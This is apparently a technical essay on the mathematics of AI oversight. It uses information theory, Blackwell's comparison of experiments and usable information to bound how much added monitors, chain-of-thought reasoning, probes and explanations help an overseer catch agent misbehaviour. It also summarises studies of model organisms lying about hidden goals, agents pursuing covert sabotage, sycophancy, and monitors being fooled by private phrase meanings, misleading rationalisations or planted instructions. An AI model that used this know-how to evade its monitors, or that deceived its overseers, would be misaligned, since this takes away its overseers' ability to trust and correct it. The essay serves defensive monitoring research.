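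Anwar and colleagues' ceiling is valid, but it is twice the one derived above. An ideal monitor's accuracy is the probability of the most likely label, so their proof has to limit how far that probability can move between two beliefs. It uses the sum of the absolute changes in all the label probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. With two labels, a shift from 50% to 60% for "misbehaviour" is also a shift from 50% to 40% for "harmless", and the sum counts both. The probability of the most likely label can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is 10 points here, so the smaller constant is enough. At 0.02 nats, their bound allows an uplift of 20 points, although no monitor could gain more than 10.

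They then ask whether reasoning that is informative about the output must also help the monitor. Since they assume that the label depends only on the prompt and the final output $O$, anything the reasoning reveals about the label must be information about the output. Expanding $I(O,Y;C|B)$ in two orders with the chain rule gives

$$I(O;C|B) = I(Y;C|B) + I(O;C|Y,B).$$

If the left side is zero, the first term on the right is zero too, and the reasoning can't improve the monitor's accuracy. Information between the reasoning and the output is therefore necessary for an improvement, but it isn't sufficient, because all of it could be in the second term. For example, if a coding agent reasons only about which variable names to use, the monitor can predict a good deal of the code's text but learns nothing about whether the code cheats its tests.

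Some researchers have argued that monitoring works best on tasks that a model can't do without reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues' analysis, the left side must be positive on such tasks, but the label's share need not be. The left side is also positive when the model makes up the reasoning afterwards to justify its output, or when the reasoning merely quotes the output. Anwar and colleagues also show that adding content to a chain of thought without removing any can't raise the best achievable log loss for any label that depends on the prompt and output. If the new content adds information about the output, it lowers that loss for at least one yes-or-no label, though perhaps not the one the overseer cares about.

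### How far a real monitor falls short

The uplift compares ideal monitors. Anwar and colleagues describe a real one as working in two stages: it predicts what output the agent will produce after this reasoning, and it judges whether such an output would be misbehaviour. Let $\epsilon$ be the average divergence of the correct belief about the label from the monitor's belief. This is also the monitor's excess log loss over the ideal monitor. They prove that the accuracy it loses relative to the ideal monitor is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and that

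$$\epsilon \;\le\; \text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error}.$$

The *information gap* is the average divergence of the agent's true distribution of outputs, given the prompt and the reasoning, from the monitor's prediction of it. The *elicitation error* is the average divergence of the correct judgement of an output from the monitor's judgement. The proof uses the chain rule to split the divergence of the true joint distribution of output and label from the monitor's version into these two terms. Looking only at the label can't increase that divergence. The sum can overstate $\epsilon$, because a monitor may be wrong about the output in ways that don't affect its verdict.

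A monitor has a large information gap if the agent gives innocent-looking phrases private meanings and the monitor takes them literally. It has a large elicitation error if it predicts exactly which code the agent will write but doesn't recognise that code as cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the main problem in current models, which have limited ability to hide messages in their reasoning. They point to earlier studies in which misleading rationalisations distracted monitors or instructions planted in the text hijacked them. Training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and outputs can narrow the information gap, while using a more capable monitor, or giving it more time to think, can reduce the elicitation error.

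If the monitor is a copy of the agent's model and uses it to predict the output, the information gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor. The copy can still have a large elicitation error, for example if it makes excuses for the agent.

The bound on the shortfall needs its full constant, unlike the bound on the uplift. Suppose the correct probability of misbehaviour is 60% and the monitor's estimate is 49.9%. The monitor then answers "harmless" and is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. The divergence is about 0.0205 nats, so $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 20.3 points, while the true loss is 20 points. The same change in belief reduces accuracy here by twice as much as it could raise it in the uplift case, because the monitor drops the right answer and also picks the wrong one.

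### When the bound is tight

Suppose the label is a fair coin and the signal is right with probability $\tfrac12 + e$. Without the signal, any guess is right half the time, so the signal raises accuracy by exactly $e$. Its information is $2e^2$ plus much smaller terms, so the bound is very slightly more than $e$.

| Signal is right | True gain in accuracy | Information | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
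| 51% | 1 point | 0.0002 nats | 1.00 point |
| 60% | 10 points | 0.0201 nats | 10.03 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 0.193 nats | 31.0 points |
| 100% | 50 points | 0.693 nats | 58.9 points |

No smaller constant would work for every problem, and neither would a ceiling proportional to the information. The square root is needed because the overseer starts exactly undecided, one of the exceptions to Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. The gain is then proportional to the shift in belief, and the information is proportional to the square of that shift.

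### Why the bound fails in the audit example

In the audit example, the worst outcome is a miss, which costs 50, and the best is a harmless action left alone, which costs nothing. So $R = 50$, and over 10,000 actions the ceiling on the value of $C$ is

$$10{,}000 \times 50 \times \sqrt{0.0116/2} \approx 38{,}000.$$

The true value is 216. Even perfect knowledge would be worth only 1,475 to an overseer who has $B$, so the bound is uninformative here.

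Each of the three inequalities contributes to the excess:

| Per 10,000 actions | |
|---|---|
| True value of $C$ after $B$ | 216 |
| $R$ times the average distance between beliefs | 5,800 |
| After Pinsker's inequality | 18,000 |
| After Jensen's inequality | 38,000 |

The first inequality loosens the ceiling the most. It allows a gain of up to 50 per unit change in the overseer's belief, as if the overseer were always exactly undecided before seeing $C$. The overseer is undecided at the 2% threshold, but its belief before seeing $C$ is either 13.9% or 0.2%. Pinsker's inequality is tight near even odds but loose near certainty. For the 8,941 actions that neither monitor flagged, seeing $C$ lowers the probability of misbehaviour by about 0.15 percentage points, while Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of 1.8 points. Jensen's inequality then roughly doubles the figure because a few actions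 shift the overseer's belief a lot and most barely shift it.

When misbehaviour is rare, a ceiling based on the square root of the information becomes looser. If a channel's error rates stay fixed while misbehaviour becomes a hundred times rarer, its information falls roughly a hundredfold, and so does the largest reduction in expected loss that any channel could achieve by preventing misses. But the square root of the information falls only about tenfold.

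A more general theorem of Györfi and colleagues largely removes this mismatch, because it allows the scale of the loss to depend on the truth. When an action is harmless, the overseer's choice makes a difference of only 1, the cost of an audit. When it is bad, the choice makes a difference of 49. Let $R_y$ be this difference when the truth is $y$. For bounded losses, their theorem replaces $R$ with the root mean square of $R_y$:

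$$\sqrt{0.01\times 49^2 + 0.99\times 1^2} = 5.$$

This lowers the ceiling tenfold, to about 3,800, but that is still above 1,475, so it doesn't help with the value of $C$ after $B$. If $C$ is the only monitor, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 4,270. This is below the 4,900 that perfect information would be worth, so it rules out some values, though the true value is 2,935.

Changing the measure of information lowers the ceiling much less. The Jensen-Shannon bound of Omanwar and colleagues, at its symmetric setting, reduces it only from 38,000 to about 35,000.

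When $B$ is already in place, the information $C$ provides falls by a fifth, from 0.0146 to 0.0116 nats, but its value falls by 93%, from 2,935 to 216. $C$ is still nearly as informative as before, but $B$ has already led the overseer to make most of the most valuable audits. No bound based only on the amount of information and the size of the losses could capture this drop in value, because it depends on where the overseer's beliefs lie relative to the threshold.

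Accuracy is also a poor guide in this example. With $B$ alone, the most accurate policy is to call every action harmless. With both monitors, the overseer can call the 81 actions that both flag bad, which raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The ceiling derived above is 7.6 points, and Anwar and colleagues' version is 15.2, even though the error rate with $B$ alone is only 1%.

### A ceiling for rare events

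When misbehaviour is rare, it helps to consider the rates at which a monitor flags bad and harmless actions separately from how common bad actions are. The false positive rate usually determines how many reviews a monitor triggers, so an overseer can fix that rate at a level reviewers can handle and ask how much misbehaviour any rule could catch at that level.

Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the evidence when the action is bad, and $P_0$ its distribution when the action is harmless. Take any rule for flagging actions on this evidence, with false positive rate $\alpha$ and true positive rate $\beta$. Then

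$$d(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) \;\le\; D(P_1\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $d$ is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions:

$$d(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) = \beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The inequality holds for the same reason as the data-processing inequality. The rule turns the evidence into a flag, and processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. *A Channel Coding Approach for Physical-Layer Authentication* (2015) uses an inequality of this form to bound how reliably a receiver can tell a genuine signal from a false one. The inequality doesn't depend on the base rate of misbehaviour, which is a considerable advantage when that rate is poorly known.

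The divergence also adds up over channels. By the chain rule for divergence, which *Identification Under the Semantic Effective Secrecy Constraint* (2025) sets out for a problem in secret communication, the divergence for $B$ and $C$ together is

$$D(P_1^{B}\,\|\,P_0^{B}) + \mathbb{E}_{B\sim P_1}\Big[D(P_1^{C|B}\,\|\,P_0^{C|B})\Big].$$

The second term is what $C$ contributes, averaged over the values that $B$ takes for bad actions. It is zero if $C$ duplicates $B$. In the audit example, the two monitors are independent given the label, so $C$ contributes as much divergence as it would on its own. The first monitor contributes 1.91 nats and the second 1.50, for a total of 3.41.

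Setting $\alpha$ to 1% and solving for the largest allowed $\beta$ gives a ceiling of about 56% with $B$ alone and 84% with both monitors. The overseer can actually achieve 16% and about 60%. $B$ alone has a false positive rate of 5%, so the overseer has to pick a fifth of the flagged actions at random, which catches a fifth of the 80% of bad actions that $B$ flags. With both monitors, the overseer can take every action that both flagged, which catches 56% of bad actions with a false positive rate of 0.25%. Adding a random 16% of the actions that only $B$ flagged raises the false positive rate to 1% and the share of bad actions caught to about 60%.

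| False positive rate | Ceiling, $B$ alone | Achievable, $B$ alone | Ceiling, both | Achievable, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.6% | 59% | 22% |
| 1% | 56% | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

To find an upper limit on the improvement from adding $C$, the overseer should subtract the rate achieved now from the ceiling with both channels. At 1%, that gives 68 points. The rise in the ceiling is not a limit, because the achievable rate can rise by more. At 1%, the ceiling rises by 28 points and the achievable rate by 44. The rise in the ceiling can also exceed the improvement. At 5%, the ceiling rises by 20 points, but $C$ adds nothing because the actions that $B$ flagged already use up the whole allowance and are the best ones to choose.

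### Turning the rates into a limit on value

By this inequality, any auditing rule that uses both monitors and catches every bad action must also audit at least 3.3% of harmless ones, which adds about 328 wasted audits to the 100 useful ones. Counting losses from both audits and misses, no other combination of rates that satisfies the inequality gives a more than negligibly lower total, so the loss with both monitors is at least about 430. The loss with $B$ alone is 1,575, so $C$ is worth at most about 1,150.

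The inequality also holds with bad and harmless actions exchanged:

$$d(\alpha\,\|\,\beta) \le D(P_0\,\|\,P_1).$$

This version limits how small the miss rate can be. Requiring both inequalities raises the lowest possible loss to about 700 and cuts the ceiling on the value of $C$ to about 870. That is still four times the true value, but well below the 1,475 that perfect knowledge would save. The square-root bound was far above 1,475. If $C$ costs 1,000 to run over these 10,000 actions, the overseer can now reject it without working out how its flags would change each decision.

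Using both directions also helps when the first inequality gives no useful limit. If a detector flags 1% of bad actions and never a harmless one, $D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)$ is infinite and the first ceiling is 100% at any false positive rate. Yet if the detector's flags are independent of $B$ given the label, it can raise the share of misbehaviour caught by at most one percentage point. The exchanged inequality still gives a ceiling of about 76% for $B$ and the detector together at a false positive rate of 1%.

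Both inequalities are loose at very low false positive rates. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) describes bounds based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence as weak in this setting. They can show that one error rate can't vanish when the limit on the other is too strict, but they can't show how large the first rate must be. The paper obtains stronger results with Rényi divergences, which, like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, are easy to compute for many independent observations.

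The extreme member of the Rényi family is easy to calculate by hand. It is the logarithm of the largest *likelihood ratio*, the most times likelier any piece of evidence is for a bad action than for a harmless one. For a flag from $B$ this ratio is 16, so no rule based on $B$ can have a true positive rate above $16\alpha$. At false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, this gives ceilings of 1.6% and 16%, which are exactly the achievable rates. For independent channels the ratios multiply, so a flag from both monitors has a ratio of $16\times 14 = 224$. At 0.1%, the ceiling is 22.4%, which is again exact. At 1%, it would be 224%, which rules nothing out, so the earlier ceiling of 84% applies instead. An overseer can compute all of these limits from the same error rates and use the lowest.

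## Telling new evidence from old evidence made easier to use

The limits so far assume an overseer who draws every conclusion that the evidence supports. A channel computed from the existing evidence adds nothing for such an overseer. Summaries, explanations and probes are often channels of this kind, but they can still help people and monitoring models by making the evidence easier to use. The overseer may be able to get the same gain another way, for instance by running a more capable monitor on the same log, but neither method can supply evidence that the overseer doesn't have.

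### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

In "Comparison of Experiments" (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. A signal $T$ is a garbling of a signal $S$ if one can reproduce $T$'s behaviour from $S$ and random noise:

$$p(t|y) = \sum_s g(t|s)\,p(s|y).$$

The probabilities $g(t|s)$ must not depend on the label $y$. By Blackwell's theorem, $S$ is at least as valuable as $T$ for every loss function and every base rate exactly when $T$ is a garbling of $S$. If $T$ is a garbling of $S$, an overseer with $S$ can use $g$ to draw a value of $T$ and then follow the best rule for $T$, which gives the same expected loss as having $T$. The converse is harder to prove. If no such $g$ exists, $T$ is more valuable than $S$ for at least one loss function and base rate.

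In the audit example, the first monitor catches 80% of bad actions, the second catches 70%, and both flag 5% of harmless ones. An overseer could match the second monitor's error rates using only the first, by passing on a random 87% of its flags and flagging a random 0.7% of the actions it didn't flag. An overseer who can have only one monitor should therefore take the first, whatever losses the errors cause.

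The second monitor was still worth 216 to an overseer who already had the first, because it flags 14 of the 20 bad actions that the first misses. The random imitation would flag hardly any of them. A channel $C$ is worthless on top of $B$ in every decision only if $I(Y;C|B)$ is zero, as it is whenever someone produces $C$ from $B$ and unrelated noise.

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of channels unranked. One such pair is the first monitor and a detector that flags 20% of bad actions and no harmless ones. When a miss costs 50 and an audit costs 1, the monitor alone saves 3,425 and the detector alone saves 980. But if the overseer has to block actions instead of auditing them, and a needless block costs as much as a missed bad action, blocking is worthwhile only when an action is more than 50% likely to be bad. Only 13.9% of the actions the monitor flags are bad, so its flags never justify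 a block, while the detector's flags always do.

An overseer who isn't sure of the losses can still check whether one channel dominates another. For a yes-or-no label, comparing the two channels' values at every possible threshold is enough. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use this result in *Explanations are a Means to an End* to evaluate explanations when the decision problem is ambiguous.

### Why an ideal reader doesn't need explanations

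Guo and colleagues consider a person who sees the features $X$ of a case, such as a chest X-ray, and a model's prediction $\hat{Y}$. A separate method computes an explanation $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, perhaps by highlighting the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. They prove that an ideal decision maker who already has $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ gains nothing from $Z$, whatever the decision.

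The proof shows that the evidence with the explanation and the evidence without it are garblings of each other. Going in one direction, the joint distribution factors as

$$p(x,\hat{y},z|y) = p(z|x,\hat{y})\,p(x,\hat{y}|y).$$

The first factor doesn't involve the label, because the features and the prediction fix the explanation. One can therefore produce the evidence with $Z$ from the evidence without it, and can go back by discarding $Z$. By Blackwell's theorem, the two are equally valuable. The same argument applies to the prediction when the person has all of the model's inputs.

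A summary of an agent's log is also a garbling of the log if the summariser uses nothing else. The summary can contain new evidence if the summariser checks the agent's downloads against a list of malicious software that the overseer doesn't have, or if it reads the original log while the overseer receives only an abridged one. Guo and colleagues warn of a similar problem in user studies. When people see simplified features but the explanation comes from the original ones, performance with the simplified features alone is no longer an upper limit.

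Anyone who expects an explanation to help assumes that its readers are not ideal. One reader may get only a noisy impression of the features, and an explanation may make the same facts easier to take in. Another may have sound beliefs but sometimes choose badly, and an explanation may help her judge when to trust the prediction. Guo and colleagues add that a reader with no idea how features or predictions relate to the truth can benefit only if the explanation directly reveals something about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

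### What a probe can add to the text

A network's weights and the text it processes determine its activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the activations as $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $O$ is the text and $\theta$ the weights, and concludes that

$$I(Y;A|O) = 0.$$

Any rule that uses the activations is also a rule that uses the text, because one can compute the activations from the text. Researchers rely on this in practice. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) fed the text from the original runs through the model again to reconstruct its computations in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Monitors trained on these reconstructions did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on the live computations.

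The equation treats the weights as known. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, study a case where the overseer doesn't know them. They use model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The researchers asked two of these about a hidden goal that only one of them has, and both said they didn't have it. Without the models' reasoning, the two transcripts look alike, so a text monitor has nothing to go on. A probe told the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

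At one threshold, this probe catches 94% of the lies and flags 3% of the honest denials. If lies and honest denials were equally common, its flag would provide about 0.51 of the 0.693 nats needed to determine whether a denial is a lie. An overseer who had the model's weights could recompute the activations, so the probe would add no information in Shannon's sense.

The probes did less well on some other organisms, with AUROCs ranging from 63% to 99.7% across eight of them. A much simpler signal, the difference between the model's log-probabilities of admitting and denying that it had lied, did about as well on the median organism, reaching 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe. An overseer who can already read those probabilities should include them in $B$ before deciding what a probe would add.

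Missing text can also make activations informative. Suppose the overseer sees an agent's actions but not its reasoning or its system prompt, the standing instructions it received at the start. If $B$ is the visible part of the text $O$ and the weights are known, then

$$I(Y;A|B) \le I(Y;O|B),$$

because the activations are a function of $O$. They can add no more than the missing text would. An overseer who can obtain that text should compare the cost of reading it with the cost of the probe.

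Even an overseer who has the full text and the weights can't work out everything they imply. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive topics. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of six models. A language model without this censorship labelled the answers by reading them, so the text was enough for a reader who knew the facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that a monitor with the same censorship would let the false answers pass. Such a monitor could find a probe very useful, even though the text already contains the information.

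### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) introduced a measure of information that takes the reader's limits into account. Its motivating example is intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but don't help someone who can't break the code.

Their definition starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor $f$ turns the evidence into a probability for each value of the label. The lowest average log loss within the family is

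$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[B](Y)\big],$$

and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no evidence. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B).$$

This is the value of $B$ to a forecaster who is scored by log loss and restricted to $\mathcal V$. The notation has an arrow because the order of the variables matters. Usable information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor, but otherwise it can behave quite differently. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text increases its usable information, whereas processing a signal can never increase its mutual information with anything. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes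 the label in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

For an added channel, the relevant quantity is the usable information beyond a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define it as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(C\to Y|B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B,C).$$

To estimate it, they train one predictor on the baseline $B$, with zeros in place of the new representation $C$, and another on both, then compare their log losses. Both predictors have $B$, so $C$ gets no credit for repeating it. Hewitt's companion article, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, describes this as excluding any knowledge that the baseline can explain.

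Another option is to train one predictor on $C$ and another on $B$, then subtract the second score from the first. The result, $I_{\mathcal V}(C\to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y)$, is at most the conditional quantity, as long as the family lets a predictor ignore $B$. The difference between the scores of two separately tested monitors is therefore a lower limit on what $C$ could add to $B$ if a predictor combined them well.

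### A channel that adds nothing new and still helps

Suppose again that misbehaviour is a mismatch between whether the user asked for a deletion and whether the agent deleted anything, but this time $B$ records both. The user asks for a deletion half the time, and the agent independently deletes something half the time. The monitor is a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. Its best forecast from $B$ is 50% in every case, because requests and deletions are each as common among mismatches as among matches.

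Now let $C$ equal 1 on tasks where both facts, $b_1$ and $b_2$, are true, and 0 otherwise. Anyone with $B$ can compute $C$, so it adds no information in Shannon's sense. But $b_1 + b_2 - 2C$ equals 1 for every mismatch and 0 for every match, so with $C$ as an input, the logistic regression can get arbitrarily close to certainty.

| | Nats |
|---|---|
| Shannon information in $C$ beyond $B$ | 0 |
| Usable information in $B$ alone | 0 |
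| Usable information in $C$ alone | 0.216 |
| Usable information in $C$ beyond $B$ | 0.693 |

Subtracting the separate scores would give $C$ a value of 0.216 nats, less than a third of what it adds. A different monitor, one that can store an answer for each of the four combinations in $B$, would gain nothing from $C$ because it already predicts the label perfectly.

The ceilings based on $I(Y;C|B)$ limit only the gain of an ideal overseer. Here they are zero, yet a rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly from $B$ and all four with $C$. For an overseer with limited ability, let $\ell_{\mathcal V}$ be the lowest expected loss within reach and $\ell$ the lowest expected loss of an ideal overseer with the same evidence. Since the limited overseer can't beat the ideal one,

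$$\ell_{\mathcal V}(B) - \ell_{\mathcal V}(B,C) \;\le\; \big[\ell_{\mathcal V}(B) - \ell(B)\big] + V(C|B).$$

The bracket is the loss from reading $B$ imperfectly. The information gap and elicitation error described by Anwar and colleagues both contribute to it. A better model, more time or clearer instructions could reduce this loss without a new channel. If $C$ is computed from $B$, the last term is zero and the whole gain has to come from reducing the same loss. $C$ may then lose its value when the overseer next upgrades the monitor.

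### Three measures of an explanation's value

Guo and colleagues distinguish how much an explanation could help from how much it helps real readers. The *theoretic value*, $V(X)$, is the gain to an ideal decision maker from seeing the features of each case instead of knowing only the base rate. It is the same for every explanation, since no explanation can add information to the features. If it is small, an explanation can help much on that task only when readers do worse than they would by relying on the base rate alone. A separate quantity, $V(Z)$, measures how much an explanation conveys by itself.

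The *human-complementary value* accounts for how well people already do without the explanation. Let $H$ be the decisions they make without it. An ideal decision maker who saw only those decisions would achieve $V(H)$, so $V(X) - V(H)$ is the potential that people have left unused. The explanation directly conveys $V(H,Z) - V(H)$ of this potential. The *behavioural value* is the change in people's actual performance when they receive the explanation in an experiment, and it can be negative.

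Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8.

However, highlighting ten random words raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is deceptive, so much of the benefit of the real highlighting may not depend on which words it marked. Perhaps any highlighting made people pay more attention to the text or to the AI model's prediction. A trial that compared the real explanation only with no explanation would not have shown that random highlighting also helps.

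In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already contain, except for one type used with the book reviews. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues note that their calculation would have predicted this disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

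They also simulated a safety audit. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and a judge had to tell which one had written a given text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, described the features in words and also acted as the judge.

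For an ideal judge, the explanation's value levelled off at about 96% of the full theoretic value once it showed three features. The simulated judge gained nothing from one or two features, but its accuracy rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. The last two features helped it slightly even though they added almost nothing for an ideal judge. The simulated judge left most of the available value unused, and Guo and colleagues suggest training as a remedy.

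In this audit, the features could also be new evidence. The proof that explanations add nothing requires that the features and the prediction determine the explanation. Here the activations also depend on which model ran, which is what the judge is trying to find out. The judge has the text but neither model's weights, so the features can add information for the same reason the probe can on the hidden-goal denials.

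### Reasoning as an added channel

The agent writes its chain of thought before it acts, and nobody can reconstruct it from the actions alone. It therefore isn't a garbling of the actions, and it can be new evidence for an overseer who sees only what the agent did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises tests of this in 24 environments, which OpenAI's paper "Monitoring Monitorability" describes in full. The monitors are language models that see either the agent's actions and final answers, its reasoning, or all of its messages.

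The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it can be compared across tests, but it doesn't measure how much a monitor improves decisions. In the audit example, the first monitor scores 0.76 and flagging whatever either monitor flags scores 0.85, but the second monitor adds no value when the loss from a miss is 30.

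OpenAI found that monitors that saw only the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. This compares two separate channels, while the value of adding reasoning is the difference between seeing all messages and seeing only the actions. But a monitor that saw all messages and used them well would do at least as well as the reasoning-only monitor, because it could ignore the actions. The gap is then a lower limit on what reasoning could add.

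Whether the reasoning gives a monitor new information depends on the label the monitor has to predict. In some of the tests, the label concerns how or why the agent did something, such as which method it used or whether a hint changed its answer. The final answer often doesn't settle this, but the reasoning may. In other tests, the label concerns a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. If the output settles the label, an ideal monitor that sees the output, as the monitor does in Anwar and colleagues' setup, gains no further information about the label from the reasoning. In that case, any improvement from adding the reasoning shows that it made the cheating easier to spot.

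When OpenAI gave monitors of its o4-mini model more computing time, the monitors' scores rose faster if they could see the model's reasoning, so spending more computing time on the actions alone was a poor substitute for seeing the reasoning. But seeing the reasoning didn't help everywhere. Monitorability was very low in a test of whether the agent had changed a moral judgement to please the user.

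*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their computations through the same layers several times. It finds the same ordering, with monitors that see only actions scoring much lower than those that see the reasoning or all messages. On some tasks, the action-only scores also fell further as the number of loops rose. In selected examples, the final answers came with shorter explanations or none. How much a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning therefore depends partly on how much the agent explains in its answer.

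OpenAI's researchers also added a channel after the agent had answered. They asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the agent's new reasoning as well. This generally raised the scores, especially when the agent had reasoned little the first time. The agent produces its follow-up response from the earlier conversation, its weights and random sampling, so an ideal overseer with the conversation and the weights would learn nothing new from it. The monitors could not work out as much on their own, and the new reasoning helped them more than the new answer alone.

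### Measured gains from adding a probe

Many studies compare a probe with a text monitor, and fewer test the two together. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and a hidden one that the user hadn't asked for. In one set of environments, their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw only actions. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On the biggest Qwen agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3.

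These figures don't include a combined monitor. The text monitors weren't given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, while the activations came from an agent that had information about the hidden task. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from text that the monitors didn't receive but that the overseer could give them directly.

To test combinations, Gao trained two monitors for each task, one on the visible text and one on the text and activations together. Gao set the thresholds in advance on separate data to keep false alarms within 5%. The tasks were recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output.

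| Task | Caught from text | Caught from text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 38% | 64% |
| Refusals | 61% | 72% |
| Planted instructions | 2 of 38 cases | 1 of 38 cases |

The 26-point gain on high-stakes requests was measured against a weak baseline that used only words and word patterns. For refusals, the baseline also included forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model, and the gain was 11 points. The activations alone caught the same 72%, so adding the text to the probe added no detections at this threshold. For planted instructions, where the baseline again included a language model's forecasts, the activations didn't help. When Gao allowed 10% false alarms, the gains on high-stakes requests and refusals fell to 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain was no longer clearly different from zero.

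A monitor's actual false-alarm rate can be well below its limit. The combined monitor with the 5% limit caught 64% of high-stakes requests and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the negative cases. The text monitor with the 10% limit caught 67% and raised false alarms on 5%. Adding the activations gave nearly the same detection rate with less than a seventh of the false alarms, which could matter more to a busy review team than the extra detections.

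All of Gao's gains are in usable information, because the text and the fixed weights determine the activations. The results don't rule out that a more capable text monitor could achieve the same gains, but a probe can still achieve them with less compute. Gao found that extracting the activations added no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time.

Google DeepMind has put probes into use mainly because of their cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) combines a probe with a language-model classifier to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and passes uncertain requests to the classifier. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination had a lower weighted error rate than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the classifier's cost. The error bars overlap,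 so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Combining them could still improve accuracy, because they make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known tricks for getting past safeguards, while the classifier missed 8.7%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as natural-sounding stories, the probe missed 42% and the classifier 21%.

Oldfield and colleagues asked whether a monitor needs the original activations, or whether the same model could learn as much by reading the text again. Their main test used the same moral questions as OpenAI's sycophancy test, with the models' written reasoning switched off. The monitor had to tell whether a model would have answered differently without the user's hint. The monitor was a small set of extra trained weights that the researchers attached to the model after the conversation ended.

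Monitors that worked from the original computations reached an average AUROC of 96% to 98% across four models. Others worked from the same words in a different format or with an added notice that the conversation was a replay, and the better of these came within 1.4 points of the original. Paraphrasing the question lowered the AUROC to between 87% and 91%. Most of the monitors' success therefore came from what the model could work out by rereading the text.

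The original computations helped more on questions where a paraphrase changed what the model would have answered without the hint. A simpler internal signal, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, had an AUROC of 92% to 96% over all questions, but its AUROC was as much as 27.5 points lower on these questions than on the rest. An overseer who already has those probabilities should test a probe on these questions separately, because most of what the probe could add doesn't show up in the average over all questions.

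## Measuring overlap between channels

A channel that mostly repeats the existing evidence adds little, however well it scores alone. *What Lies Beyond Perception* covers the extreme case of complete overlap. It treats a monitor as a partition that sorts situations into groups whose members the monitor can't tell apart. One monitor might sort an agent's actions by whether they delete files, and another by whether they touch anything outside the project folder. Together they sort actions into four groups, and this finer partition is called their *join*. A third monitor adds discrimination only if it splits one of those groups. If it flags only deletions outside the project folder, it splits none of them and adds nothing, even though neither of the first two monitors could identify those deletions alone.

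A monitor that fails this test is a function of the existing evidence, so $I(Y;C|B) = 0$. A monitor that passes may still add no information about misbehaviour. For example, a monitor that records whether an action happened on a weekday might split all four groups without helping to identify which actions are bad.

### The audit example with shared mistakes

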